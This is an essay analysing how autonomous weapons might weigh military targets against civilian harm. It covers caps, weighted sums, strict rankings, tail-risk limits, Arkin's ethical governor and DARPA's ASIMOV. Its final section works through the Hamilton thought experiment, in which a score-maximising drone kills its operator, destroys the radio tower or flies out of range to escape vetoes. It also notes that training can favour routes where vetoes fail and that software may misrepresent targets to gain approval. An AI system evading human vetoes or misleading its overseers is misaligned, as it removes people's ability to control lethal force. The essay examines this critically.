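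Doubt about the target's identity exposes the same weakness. Suppose the vehicle has a 50 percent chance of being the launcher and is otherwise a lorry with a civilian driver. The small weapon's expected gain falls from 6 to 3. Its expected civilian deaths rise from 0.5 to 0.8, because the attack has a 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 chance of killing the driver. That is still below the cap of one, so a machine that relies on the cap alone fires. A machine that uses a weighted sum with w = 5 scores the attack at 3 − 0.2 − 4 = −1.2 and holds fire. Sharkey's objection about uncertain targets concerns cases like this, and the weighted sum handles this one better than the cap.

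The two rules can be combined by using a cap to limit which options the software may consider and a weighted sum to choose among those that remain. Elands and colleagues mention this possibility, in which programmers hard-code some rules of engagement as a "red line". They accept that it may produce lower-scoring choices, but think people would trust and understand the system more easily. In the example, software using both rules would not switch to the large weapon when the launcher's value rises, and it would hold fire on the doubtful lorry.

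A cap's effect depends on whether it applies to each attack or to an average. In the most common mathematical form, a constrained Markov decision process, it applies to the average over everything the machine does. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) note in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* that the best plan under such a cap may require the machine to choose at random. In the example, the aircraft could randomly use the large weapon one time in seven and the small one the other six. The average would be 4/7 + 3/7 = 1 expected death, exactly at the cap, and the chance of destroying the launcher would rise from 60 to about 64 percent. But a commander who believed she had ruled out the large weapon would find it used in one attack out of seven. To prevent that, the cap has to apply to each attack separately.

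### A strict ranking of goals

A strict ranking compares options on the most important goal first and uses the next goal only to break ties. Mathematicians call this lexicographic because it works like alphabetical order.

If sparing civilians comes first, the aircraft in the example always holds fire, because zero expected deaths is better than 0.5, however valuable the launcher is. If destroying the launcher comes first, the software always picks the large weapon. Even if the small weapon had a 0.89 chance of success, the software would accept 3.5 more expected deaths to raise that chance by one percentage point.

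Shakerinava and colleagues derive the ranking from an assumption they call "Safety First", which treats one outcome as so bad that any chance of it, however small, outweighs every other difference between two options. They show that no single score can represent such preferences, so the machine has to track both the probability of safety and the expected gain if all goes well. In their example of a path past a danger zone, a robot using the strict ranking takes the long way round, while one using a weighted sum cuts through a corner of the zone to save distance. Robots can often take a longer route, but when a launcher stands beside houses, the only equivalent is to leave it alone. The researchers also say that strict rankings suit only goals that people can't trade off, and that such goals may be uncommon in practice.

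Designers sometimes try to imitate a ranking by giving the higher goal a very large weight. *LPPG-RL* (2025), a paper on training machines to follow ranked goals, criticizes this approach because people must set the weights by hand and the weights don't guarantee the higher goal. In the example, a weight above 11.6 makes the software hold fire when the launcher is worth 10. The weight must exceed 119.6 if the launcher is worth 100, and 1,199.6 if it is worth 1,000, so a high enough target value can overcome any weight.

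Rankings are more useful for choosing between equally effective attacks. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, imagines a weapon calculating which corner of a building to strike to reduce harm. If striking either corner would be equally effective, a ranking with the target first and civilians second selects the less harmful one. But exact ties are rare when software calculates to several decimal places, so designers usually need some slack. Shakerinava and colleagues cite earlier work that allows each goal to fall short of its best value by a set amount. With a slack of one expected death, a civilians-first ranking in the example would allow both holding fire and using the small weapon, and then choose the small weapon.

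### What an average hides

The small weapon's 0.5 expected deaths could mean an even chance of killing one person or nobody, or it could mean a 95 percent chance of killing nobody and a 5 percent chance of killing ten people, because the munition occasionally goes astray and hits a full house. The weighted sum and the cap treat these two attacks as identical. *SteinGate* (2026), a paper on safe machine learning, describes the general problem that a limit on the average allows a machine to offset rare catastrophes against many harmless runs.

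A probability limit accounts for the spread of outcomes directly. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) lists uses in spacecraft control, finance and electricity supply, where engineers limit the probability of a lost vehicle, a bankruptcy or a blackout. If the commander allows at most a 1 percent chance of killing five or more civilians, the rule forbids the attack that may destroy a full house and permits the attack with an even chance of one death. If she instead allows at most a 10 percent chance of killing anyone, the results are reversed. Neither limit is obviously wrong, so someone has to decide whether rare large disasters are worse than frequent small ones.

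A probability limit also ignores how far the harm exceeds the threshold. A 1 percent chance of killing six people and a 1 percent chance of killing sixty both pass the commander's first test. To capture the difference, *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) measures the average harm in the worst tenth of runs. The attack with an even chance of one death scores 1. The one with a 5 percent chance of ten deaths scores 5, because ten people die in half of those worst runs and nobody dies in the other half.

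Tetteh and Fleming applied this measure to simulated robots that had learned to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. Each run had a limit of 25 penalty points. Across five standard training methods and three navigation tasks, the worst tenth of runs averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times that limit. Most of these robots also exceeded the limit on average across all runs, so the overall average would have been enough to reveal the problem. The exception was a method whose robots averaged 19 points across all runs but 139 in the worst tenth. These simulated robots are very different from armed aircraft, but an acceptable average can hide severe outcomes in both cases.

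Probability limits are harder to calculate than limits on averages. Lu and Yi (2026) explain in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* that average harm adds up from one step to the next, but the probability of exceeding a total depends on the whole course of events. Their method therefore tracks how much of the allowed harm remains at each step. This would matter for a weapon that attacks more than once. One attack with a 5 percent chance of killing ten people may seem tolerable, but over twenty such attacks, the chance that at least one kills ten people is about 64 percent.

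*Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (2026) summarises another approach, in which planners divide the permitted risk in advance. A commander who accepts a 3 percent chance of serious harm might allot 1 percent each to the houses, the road and the patrol. The chance that at least one of them is seriously harmed then cannot exceed the sum of the three limits, which is 3 percent. This method is overly cautious when an attack endangers only the road, because the risk must stay under 1 percent even though the commander would have accepted 3.

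Rare events are also hard to estimate. If a disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening, a hundred simulated attacks have about a 37 percent chance of showing none at all. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, avoid counting disasters and use an old inequality that needs only the average and the variance, a measure of spread:

P(C ≥ k) ≤ variance ÷ (variance + (k − average)²), for any k above the average

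For the attack with a 5 percent chance of ten deaths, the average is 0.5 and the variance is 4.75. The inequality puts the chance of killing five or more people at no more than 19 percent, while the real chance is 5 percent. This estimate is cautious, but under a 10 percent limit it would make the software reject the attack even though the attack meets the limit.

All these methods need a forecast of the spread of possible outcomes, whereas the American collateral damage estimate yields a single number. Bogdanowicz and Patel, who worked at a US Army arsenal, calculated the chance of killing any given number of friendly or neutral parties, which is what a probability limit requires. Their inputs included the location of everyone in the area. An aircraft that doesn't know whether a family is at home lacks that information, so it would have to guess whether a strike met even a precise probability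 limit.

### Who chooses the weights?

The weights in the example express moral judgements, although they look like engineering settings. With w = 5, destroying the launcher is worth two civilian lives if its value is set at 10, and twenty if its value is set at 100. The same settings make one friendly casualty count as much as four civilian deaths, and an engineer could put that ranking into the software without noticing.

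Ramirez and colleagues explain why such choices easily go unnoticed. A weight has meaning only in relation to the other numbers in the score. If someone multiplies every value and cost in the example by ten, the aircraft behaves as before, though w has risen from 5 to 50. And when someone weakens a requirement by lowering its weight, the change "passes for hyperparameter tuning", the routine adjustment of a program's settings. Their example is a language model that must never give unsafe answers. If a weight replaces that requirement, the model may end up giving a few unsafe answers in exchange for being slightly more helpful, and nobody has to disclose the trade-off.

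Elands and colleagues would answer that writing down the weights makes moral choices more open. Courts, allies and campaigners could inspect and dispute published weights, whereas a commander under pressure may never explain how she balanced a target against the people near it. They also point out that automated damage estimates already depend on software designers' decisions about what to count and how to treat uncertainty.

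This is persuasive for the weights that legislators set, but the commander would still set the weights of the mission's goals. If a parliament approves a weight of 5 per civilian death, an officer can largely cancel its effect by raising the value of a launcher from 10 to 100. Elands and colleagues require the mission's goals to comply with the ethical ones, but a weighted sum alone can't enforce that. The legislators must also either fix the range of target values or add a cap.

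The weight given to a harm also depends on why it is counted. *Should We Turn the Robots Loose?* (Hilliker, 2010), a student paper at the US Naval War College, advises planners to use autonomous lethal systems when reducing casualties matters more than avoiding "strategic communications setbacks due to collateral damage". Taken literally, this advice makes the weight of a civilian death depend on the damage it does to the campaign's reputation, so an unreported death would count for almost nothing. A planner who counts the death as a loss in itself would give it a different weight in the same formula.

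One way to leave the judgement to the commander is to show her the possible trade-offs before she chooses. *Minimization of Collateral Damage in Airdrops and Airstrikes* (Dillenburger, 2012), a US Air Force dissertation, treats an airstrike as a problem with two goals, lethality and low collateral risk, and presents an algorithm that finds the aim points where planners can't improve one without worsening the other. Dillenburger found that changing the guidelines, damage model or weapon significantly moved the best aim point. A commander could choose from these aim points without assigning a numerical value to a life, but only if she chooses before the link fails and the launcher stays where she expected it to be.

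A cap is a moral choice too, but Ramirez and colleagues say it has the advantage of stating a level that others can check. A lawyer or a journalist can understand "no more than one expected death" but not "w = 5". Checking a cap on deaths from strikes is harder than checking most engineering limits. One attack that kills three people doesn't prove that the expected number was above one, so investigators would need data from many strikes and reliable death counts from the ground. Garlasco says the US military has stopped collecting those counts.

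### When a cap forbids the attack that would save most lives

So far, holding fire has caused no harm. Suppose now that the launcher is preparing to fire at a town and will kill an average of 20 civilians there if it is not destroyed. This figure is also invented.

| Option | Expected deaths from the attack | Expected deaths in the town | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large weapon | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Small weapon | 0.5 | 8 | 8.5 |
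| Hold fire | 0 | 20 | 20 |

If the commander caps expected deaths from the attack at one, the aircraft uses the small weapon, and on average 2.5 more people die than if it had used the large one. If the commander lowers the cap to 0.4, the aircraft is not allowed to attack at all, and the expected number of deaths rises to 20.

If the cap also covers deaths in the town, all three options exceed it, including holding fire, so the software has no permitted choice. Lu and Yi's algorithm returns "UNRESOLVED" when it can't certify any plan within the limits. It may do so even when a lawful plan exists, because it rounds risks up to be safe. A researcher can then collect more data or relax the limit, but an aircraft that keeps circling after this result is in effect holding fire.

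Tightening a limit may also fail to make the machine safer. On one of Tetteh and Fleming's navigation tasks, the robots almost stopped reaching their goal as the penalties grew, yet their worst runs still exceeded the safety limit more than fivefold. In other tasks, where simulated walking and running robots had to stay below a speed limit, several methods met the limit even in the worst runs and kept performing well. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the results differed because runs that are both safe and successful are more common in some tasks than in others. In the navigation tasks, hazards may have stood where the robot needed to go. Attacking a launcher parked among houses seems more like the navigation tasks than the speed-limit tasks.

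A strict ranking by total deaths would choose the large weapon here. So would a weighted sum that gave deaths in the town and deaths near the launcher the same weight, if that weight were large enough. One reason to keep the cap anyway is the moral view that killing people is worse than failing to save them. Another is that the forecast of four deaths is more reliable, because it is based on a blast near known houses, while the forecast of 20 depends on what the launcher's crew intends, where its missiles land and whether the town has shelters.

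In the example, the better choice depends on that second forecast. Compared with the small weapon, the large one adds 3.5 expected deaths near the launcher and raises the chance of stopping the launch by 0.3. It saves lives overall only if the launcher would otherwise kill more than 3.5 ÷ 0.3, or about 12 people. If the software predicts 20 deaths but the true figure is 10, following the cap leads to the better choice. If a machine may exceed its cap whenever it predicts that doing so will save enough lives, its safety therefore depends on how accurately it predicts enemy behaviour.

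Under the old American casualty cut-off value, a higher authority could still approve a strike whose expected civilian casualties exceeded the cut-off. Without a radio link, the aircraft can't get that approval, so the cut-off becomes an absolute ban on such strikes. A commander who wants an exception for a launcher about to fire has to write it before take-off, with its own higher cap and a description of what the aircraft must observe before the exception applies.

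## What did the ethical governor do, and did it work?

Between 2006 and 2009, the roboticist Ronald Arkin tried to build software that would keep an armed robot within limits people had written before its mission. His project is the best-documented attempt to make a robot weigh a target against civilian harm. Arkin and his students at the Georgia Institute of Technology had a three-year, $300,000 grant from the US Army Research Office, according to the computing magazine Communications of the ACM. They spent the first year surveying military personnel, roboticists and policymakers about lethal robots, the second designing a system, and the third building and testing a prototype.

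The main component was an "ethical governor", which Arkin named after the device James Watt used to keep a steam engine within safe limits. The governor checks each lethal action the robot's other software proposes, just before the robot can carry it out. In simulated missions, it blocked and permitted attacks as its designers intended. But the team did not test it in the field, and the simulation gave the governor information that a real weapon would have to determine on its own, above all who was a combatant.

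### The four parts of the design

*Ethical Restraint of Lethal Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Arkin, 2014), aimed at a defence industry audience, lists the governor as one of four components. Another component, ethical behavioural control, builds limits into the routines that propose actions, so that the robot makes fewer unacceptable proposals. The team left it out of the governor's demonstrations, and the simulated aircraft tried to attack every enemy it identified, so the governor had attacks to stop.

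The third component, the ethical adaptor, changes the robot's constraints after the robot breaks a rule, for example by restricting its weapons, to make a repeat less likely. Arkin's team experimented with simulated guilt for this purpose. The adaptor can only help if the robot detects its mistake or is told about it. If a robot misidentifies a lorry as a launcher and destroys it, nothing triggers the simulated guilt, and nobody can correct the robot if the radio has failed.

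The fourth component, the responsibility advisor, tells the people deploying the robot what they are authorising and handles their attempts to overrule the governor.

### When the governor permits an attack

The governor uses two kinds of rule. A prohibition forbids an attack in certain circumstances, and an obligation requires one. Each rule has a plain-language explanation for people and a logical formula for the software. It also has a label showing whether it comes from the law of war or the rules of engagement, and a switch that makes it active or inactive for the mission. The governor stores the legal rules in a long-term memory that can be changed only with two people's permission, and the rules of engagement in a short-term memory that people fill for each mission.

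Other software turns sensor data, maps and mission orders into statements that are either true or false, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" (the area where the commander allows attacks). When the robot proposes an attack, the software works these statements out afresh, and the governor goes through five checks:

1. Has someone authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and is there a military need?
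2. Is the robot sure enough of what the target is? People set the required level of certainty before the mission.
3. Is the attack free of every active prohibition? A single violation blocks it.
4. Does at least one obligation require the attack?
5. Is there a weapon and a release position that would keep the damage acceptable?

If any answer is no, the robot holds fire. When a prohibition blocks the attack, the governor reports which one, so the operator or the planning software can look for another course of action. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot is supposed to ask friendly forces to take the target prisoner.

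The fourth check makes the governor stricter than the law, which permits many attacks that nobody has ordered. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan argue in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* that a robot should use lethal force only where its orders require it, partly because this makes it easier to say who is responsible. A robot built this way ignores any kind of target that nobody has listed.

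The governor has no similar default for things that need protection. Its prohibitions cover only what somebody has written down and the robot has detected. In the example of the aircraft and the launcher, no prohibition would cover the fuel store on the riverbank unless someone had written one. The software might still count damage to the building, but not the pollution of the river.

The second check also discards useful information, because the governor treats the identification as settled once the robot's certainty passes the threshold. If the threshold is 90 percent and the robot's estimates are accurate, on average one in ten vehicles that only just pass will not be a launcher, but the damage calculation in the fifth check will leave out its driver. This is the difficulty Sharkey raised about uncertain targets. A higher threshold reduces the problem but makes the robot miss more real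 launchers.

### How much damage it accepts

For the fifth check, people give each target a "military necessity" rating from 1 to 5, which is in effect its priority. A table then sets the maximum collateral damage the governor will accept. Arkin's team described the values in the prototype as purely hypothetical.

| Military necessity | Most collateral damage accepted |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
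| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

The categories are as vague as those in the lawyers' grids. Because there is no category above "high", only the prohibitions limit the harm at level 5, unless someone sets an upper limit for "high".

The software then searches for a way to attack, starting with the most effective weapon and trying every release position from which that weapon would destroy the target. It rejects positions that would break a prohibition. For each of the others, it estimates what the team called "carnage", a total that covers damaged buildings and casualties among civilians, enemy fighters and friendly forces. It keeps the position with the lowest total. If that total is too high for the target's priority, it searches again with a less effective weapon. If no weapon has an acceptable position, the robot doesn't attack.

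The governor uses a weighted sum within hard constraints, both described in the previous section, so someone has to decide how much a building counts against a life. The order of the search also matters, because the search stops at the first acceptable weapon, even if a weaker one would do much less harm.

In the earlier example, the large weapon is expected to kill 4 civilians and the small one 0.5. Suppose "low" damage means up to one expected death and "medium" means up to five. When the target's priority is level 2, the governor rejects the large weapon and uses the small one. At level 3, it accepts the large weapon without evaluating the small one, so raising the priority by one level increases the expected deaths eightfold. It would make the same choice even if the small weapon were almost as likely to succeed. A lawyer could reasonably object that this ignores the duty to take precautions,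 which applies even when the harm is not excessive.

### The cemetery and the taxi

Arkin's team reported two demonstrations of the governor in detail. In both, a simulated uncrewed aircraft flew a set route with four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound guided bombs. It could attack groups of soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside two kill zones. The team set the military necessity at 2.

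In the first demonstration, the aircraft detected enemy fighters at a funeral in a cemetery inside a kill zone. Its control software proposed an attack, but the governor blocked it because attacks near cultural landmarks were prohibited and the cemetery counted as one. The team based the scenario on a September 2006 news report that the US military had declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral, so the governor's output matched the military's decision.

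The ethical governor's rule on cultural property is broader than the law it was meant to express. The written explanation prohibits attacks on cultural property, while the formula blocks an atton any identified target *near* a cultural landmark. This is more cautious, but it would also protect a launcher beside a monument that was about to fire on a town. Someone translating a law into logic can unintentionally make it stricter or looser.

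The second demonstration involved an enemy convoy with a hospital to its west, a crowded apartment building to its north and a parked taxi to its south. No prohibition applied to the convoy itself, and an obligation required enemy convoys to be engaged, so the governor searched for a way to attack. It rejected positions from which a bomb would have damaged the hospital or the apartment building, and found one that spared both. It permitted the attack from that position, although doing so put the people in the taxi at risk of death.

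This is the clearest case of the trade-off in Arkin's work, and the result is debatable. The target had a low priority, and the software treated the possible death of the taxi's occupants as acceptable, although the aircraft also had missiles that might have spared them. In the team's invented weapon data, the bomb could harm non-combatants up to 2,000 feet away and had a 90 percent chance of success against a small convoy. A Hellfire missile could harm them up to 20 feet away and had a 20 percent chance of success. If each shot were independent, firing all four missiles would have had a 59 percent chance of success (1 − 0.8⁴). Some commanders would prefer that option, or would wait for the convoy to drive on. The search as described could not find either option, because it evaluated one weapon at a time and could not assign a value to waiting.

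Neither demonstration tested whether the robot could recognise what it was looking at. The simulation supplied the identity of the fighters, the convoy and the taxi, and the locations of the cemetery and the hospital. Arkin's team called accurate identification a major assumption of the research. In 2014, Arkin still listed it as an unsolved problem, along with recognising that a fighter has surrendered or been wounded and judging military necessity in the field. The demonstrations show that software can apply written limits consistently when its information is right. They did not test what happens when a target is misidentified, which the US military's damage estimation method treats as the main source of collateral damage.

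### Overruling the governor

Arkin and his team designed the responsibility advisor partly to answer Robert Sparrow, a philosopher who had argued that fully autonomous weapons are unethical because nobody could fairly be held responsible for their war crimes. Before a mission, the advisor checks the operator's identity and training. The operator chooses from missions that a superior has approved and confirms each obligation to use force. She then reviews any prohibitions that have changed since she was trained, and types her name to accept responsibility.

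Arkin and colleagues tested the advisor with an experimenter playing an inexperienced user. One of the two missions was the Taliban funeral. The other came from video of an American Apache helicopter crew who shot three people planting a bomb and were then told to kill the one who was wounded. The advisor displayed the right obligations and prohibitions for both missions. The test did not measure whether these warnings lead people to make better decisions, which was left for later experiments.

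An operator can also accept a rule without foreseeing what it will do. For example, an operator who confirms that "enemy convoys must be engaged" doesn't know that a taxi will be next to a convoy.

During the mission, the operator can stop an attack immediately and without anyone's agreement. If the operator wants to order an attack that the governor has blocked, the advisor shows them each rule the attack would break, two authorised people must send separate messages, and the system reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues say it might be wiser to leave out the option to override a block, so that the system can only err by not firing.

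Both kinds of override need a working link. If the radio fails, nobody can order an attack that the governor has blocked or stop one that it has permitted. The governor would also lose the intelligence that a US military network was supposed to supply to help confirm what each target was. Its rules would still run, but only on the aircraft's own sensor readings and stored data.

### Could robots behave better than soldiers?

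Arkin built this system because soldiers often break the rules. *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* cites a 2006 survey of American soldiers and Marines in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's office. About 10 percent reported mistreating non-combatants, by hitting or kicking them or damaging property unnecessarily. Seventeen percent agreed that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. Forty-five percent of soldiers and 60 percent of Marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. Mistreatment was more common among those who were angry or had seen heavy combat.

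He is convinced that robots can do better than this, though he doesn't expect them to be perfect. His first reason is that a robot doesn't have to protect itself. A soldier at a checkpoint who isn't sure about an approaching car may shoot because he could be killed if he waits. A robot could wait, move closer or let itself be destroyed, taking on a risk that would otherwise fall on the people in the car.

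Arkin also expects robots to have better sensors and to combine information faster. They would not feel fear or anger, and they could report soldiers who commit crimes. He thinks they could avoid "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. He says this may have contributed to the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

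The argument about self-protection is a good one, but most of the benefit comes from taking people out of the vehicle. The crew of a remotely piloted drone are also out of danger and can also wait. A fair test of autonomy in the air would compare it with those crews, whom Arkin criticises for killing at a distance that hides the consequences. Once the link fails, the crew can no longer do anything, so the choice is between an autonomous attack and no attack, and holding fire doesn't require a robot to be better than a soldier.

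Whether a robot will sacrifice itself also depends on its owner. An army with few, expensive robots may program them to protect themselves. Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that an armed robot won't necessarily put civilians' lives above its own survival, though they think an ethical one must.

The survey shows how soldiers behave and what they believe, but there were no figures for armed robots in similar conditions to compare it with. Much of what it recorded, such as kicking people and wrecking their homes, also differs from the errors a robot aircraft would make. The aircraft could bomb the wrong building, for example, and its lack of anger wouldn't prevent that.

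*Just War and Robots' Killings* (2015), a philosophy paper, treats Arkin as an example of a minority view, that using such robots is justified as long as fewer people would die than if human soldiers fought. That justification depends on a measurement that nobody had made, and Arkin would agree that it is a long way off. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he calls his own work "baby-steps" and supports a moratorium on deployment until the technology meets international standards.

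### What Sharkey and Matthias object to

Sharkey's objection that no known metric can measure military advantage applies directly to the governor's scale of 1 to 5. In both Arkin's design and Zając's proposal, a person makes that judgement, which may be out of date by the time the robot finds the target.

Sharkey also warned in 2012 that describing robots in human terms obscures the legal questions. Arkin's project used many such terms, including "guilt" and "humane-oids". "Rule checker" would be a plainer name for the governor, and would be less likely to make people expect it to make a weapon humane.

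In his general answer to critics, Arkin says that declaring something impossible doesn't make it so, and points to supersonic aircraft, submarines and self-driving cars. He sees no fundamental scientific barrier to robots that follow the law better than soldiers do, and thinks they could do so without a person's full moral abilities, though "not soon and not easily". This is a fair reply to anyone who says such a robot can never exist, but it isn't a reason to trust one now, and Arkin doesn't claim it is.

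He would also limit these weapons to wars between states, excluding counterinsurgency, and have them work alongside soldiers rather than replace them. His 2014 list of missions includes clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding a demilitarised zone. These limits bring him closer to his critics, but clearing rooms seems inconsistent with his aim of keeping robots away from civilians, who may still be living in a defended town.

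In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argues that comparing an ethical governor to Watt's steam-engine governor is misleading because it hides a conflict of interest. The owner of a steam engine wants it to run at a safe speed, so the governor helps him, but an army wants to win, and an ethical governor will sometimes get in its way. The same army designs and operates the governor and decides how strict it should be. Matthias also argues that morality involves conscience and dissent, not only correcting deviations from a reference action.

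In an interview with Reisener and Lehr (2012), *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden, damit der Einsatz autonomer*, Matthias discussed rules of engagement from the Kosovo conflict that Arkin had quoted as the sort a robot could follow. One rule protected civilians and civilian objects. Another, as Matthias reads it, made any aircraft flying in enemy airspace under the enemy's control a legitimate target, which would include airliners. He concludes that such rules contradict each other and cannot serve as moral guidance. He adds that armies write them in secret, so nobody outside can check whether the code follows them.

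The governor can handle the contradiction better than Matthias suggests. Prohibitions take priority over obligations, so a robot that recognises an airliner holds fire even if another rule requires it to attack. The danger is again misidentification, because the robot may fail to recognise the airliner.

Matthias's point about secrecy is harder to answer. Arkin's two-person rule for changing the legal constraints protects against one careless or malicious person, but not against an army that wants looser limits. The advisor explains the constraints to the operator, not to the public or the people living near the target. Matthias would have independent outsiders build the moral software and would publish its code.

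Matthias and Arkin also disagree about disobedience. Matthias points out that some soldiers refused immoral orders under the Nazis and during the Arab Spring, and that machines would have obeyed. Arkin and colleagues want robots to refuse unethical orders too, and the governor can block an attack that the operator wants. But it can do so only on grounds that someone has programmed into it. A government planning a massacre would leave those grounds out, but it couldn't be sure that its conscripts would obey.

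Matthias had argued earlier that if nobody can predict what a learning machine will do, it is unjust to hold its operator responsible. Arkin and colleagues replied by keeping this kind of learning out of the ethical components and using explicit rules that people can read and correct. Any changes would have to be made between missions and explained to the operator. This answers Matthias's objection for the rules themselves, but the system has to recognise a hospital before it can apply a rule about hospitals. If learned software does the recognising, his objection applies to that software.

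### From building ethics to measuring it

Communications of the ACM reported that Arkin had received little or no feedback from the Defense Department, and that it was unclear whether the department meant to use his system. His 2014 list of open problems included the lack of benchmarks for ethical machines. In January 2024, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, invited proposals for a programme to address that problem, called ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values).

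According to DARPA (2024), its ASIMOV programme aims to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to act in it. The programme is not a new governor, since it does not build weapons or design algorithms for them. The research teams are developing software that can generate many variations of a scenario at increasing levels of difficulty. Applied to Arkin's convoy, such a tool might move the taxi closer, fill it with children or make the convoy harder to identify, and record when the system's decisions become unacceptable, which two staged demonstrations can't show.

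Any such score needs a standard of acceptable behaviour. DARPA defines "military operational values" as the principles that guide military personnel in operations, and treats following the commander's intent as a key part of the work. But a system could follow its commander's intent perfectly and still do wrong if the intent is bad, which is a new form of the conflict of interest Matthias raised. DARPA meets one of his demands by promising to make the work public and the tools open to everyone, and it has set up an advisory group on ethical, legal and social questions. But the seven contractors include the weapons makers Lockheed Martin, RTX and Saab, which are not the independent outsiders he had in mind. The University of New South Wales also has a contract, shared with researchers at Arizona State University, according to ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework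 for measuring ethical readiness* (2025).

Keller's *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* describes ASIMOV as a two-phase, 24-month programme. When DARPA announced the contracts in December 2024, programme manager T. J. Klausutis said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". DARPA plans to demonstrate the benchmarks virtually, as Arkin did with his governor. A simulated test can include poor images and misleading signals if its designers add them, but the reliability of the score will depend on how well they understand the ways real sensors fail.

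## What goes wrong when a machine is rewarded for destroying targets?

The best-known example of a weapon pursuing a badly chosen goal is a simulation that never took place. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described it in May 2023 at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference on air combat in London. *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* (Robinson and Bridgewater, 2023; passage quoted in Willison, 2023) summarises his talk. In the scenario, a drone had to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, and a person gave the final "go" or "no-go". Training had reinforced destroying the sites as the preferred result, so the drone attacked the operator because the "no-go" decisions got in the way.

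Hamilton also said the trainers tried to fix the problem by teaching the software that killing the operator was bad, but the drone instead destroyed the communication tower the operator used to hold it back, according to the news site Aviacionline.

The simulation never took place. Hamilton soon told the society that he "misspoke" and that it was a "thought experiment". In a correction reproduced in Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer*, he said, "We've never run that experiment", and that the Air Force had not tested any armed AI in this way, in reality or in simulation. The Air Force also denied the story, according to Digby's Blog's *Air Force denies AI “killed” operators in simulation*.

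Hamilton maintained that the outcome was plausible and that nobody needed an experiment to see why. He was right about a machine that only maximises its score, though the argument depends on details his story left out.

### Why a veto is worth removing

Some machines choose or learn what to do by maximising a score, and the rule that scores the outcomes is called a reward function. Suppose a drone has ten missiles, can reach ten missile sites and never misses. It earns 10 points for each site it destroys, and nothing else affects the score. The operator vetoes three of the sites because people live beside them.

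If the drone obeys, it destroys seven sites and scores 70. If it uses one missile on the operator, it can destroy nine sites with the rest and score 90. The operator's death takes no points off the score because the reward function doesn't include it. But the vetoes take off 30 points, so any way of escaping them that loses fewer than 30 raises the score. The software can choose the attack without any hostility towards the operator, just by comparing the two scores.

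The designers might now subtract 100 points for killing the operator, and later another 100 for destroying the radio tower. The drone could still fly a longer route out of the operator's radio range. Suppose that leaves it enough fuel to attack only eight sites.

| Course of action | Points for sites only | With a penalty for killing the operator | With a further penalty for destroying the tower |
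|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the vetoes | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Attack the operator first | 90 | −10 | −10 |
| Destroy the tower first | 90 | 90 | −10 |
| Fly out of radio range | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Each penalty rules out one way of escaping the vetoes, but the vetoes still leave the software 30 points worse off. The software therefore moves on to the next best way of escaping them, which the designers have to anticipate.

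The score also leaves out the people living beside the three vetoed sites. If the software lost enough points for killing them, it would leave those sites alone even without a veto. That would be a better fix than protecting the tower, but it works only for harms that the designers have foreseen and the drone can detect. For example, the operator may have vetoed a site because a friendly patrol had just moved next to it, and the drone would not detect the patrol.

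Software can acquire the same behaviour without a concept of an operator. In reinforcement learning, a program tries many actions, and training makes it more likely to repeat those that led to high scores. If simulated radio messages often fail behind hills, a drone that flies there will receive fewer vetoes and score higher, so training will favour those routes. An engineer might notice only that the drone tends to fly through valleys.

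Limiting the actions available to the software is one design choice that would invalidate the argument. For example, a program that can only pick from a list of detected radars cannot aim at its operator.

A drone can raise its score by attacking its operator only if it treats silence as permission to fire. If every launch needs a "go" from the operator, a drone that kills the operator can't score any more points. Hamilton's drone supposedly needed a person's final decision, and the published account doesn't explain how it could keep firing once that person was dead. But a weapon that needs a "go" for each launch can't fire when an enemy jams the radio, and jamming is one of the main reasons for wanting an autonomous weapon.

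If the software is rewarded in training for each strike an operator approves, it would score better by presenting targets in whatever way gets approval. For example, it might show the operator a close-up of a launcher that leaves out nearby houses.

### What the remedies fix

One remedy is to make the machine uncertain about its goal, so that a veto gives it information about what people want. Suppose the software estimates a 70 percent chance that the operator would want a site destroyed, which would score 10 points, and a 30 percent chance that the attack would be a serious mistake, which would score −40. Attacking without asking has an expected score of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5. If the operator knows the right answer, asking first has an expected score of 0.7 × 10 = 7, because a veto prevents the mistake. The software therefore does better by keeping the operator alive and in contact.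 If the radio fails, it holds fire, because that scores 0 and attacking has an expected score of −5.

If the operator sometimes makes mistakes, the software scores higher by asking only when its confidence is low enough. At 99 percent confidence, attacking without asking scores 9.9 − 0.4 = 9.5. Asking a perfect operator would score 9.9, but asking one who wrongly vetoes a tenth of the good targets would score only 8.9, so the software does better by ignoring that operator. That may be right if its confidence is justified, but software that has mistaken a lorry for a launcher may also report 99 percent.

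Another remedy is to penalise side effects in general, by subtracting points for every change the machine makes beyond its task. The machine would then lose points for destroying the tower, even if nobody had thought to penalise that specifically. It would lose almost none for flying behind a hill, though, because that changes so little.

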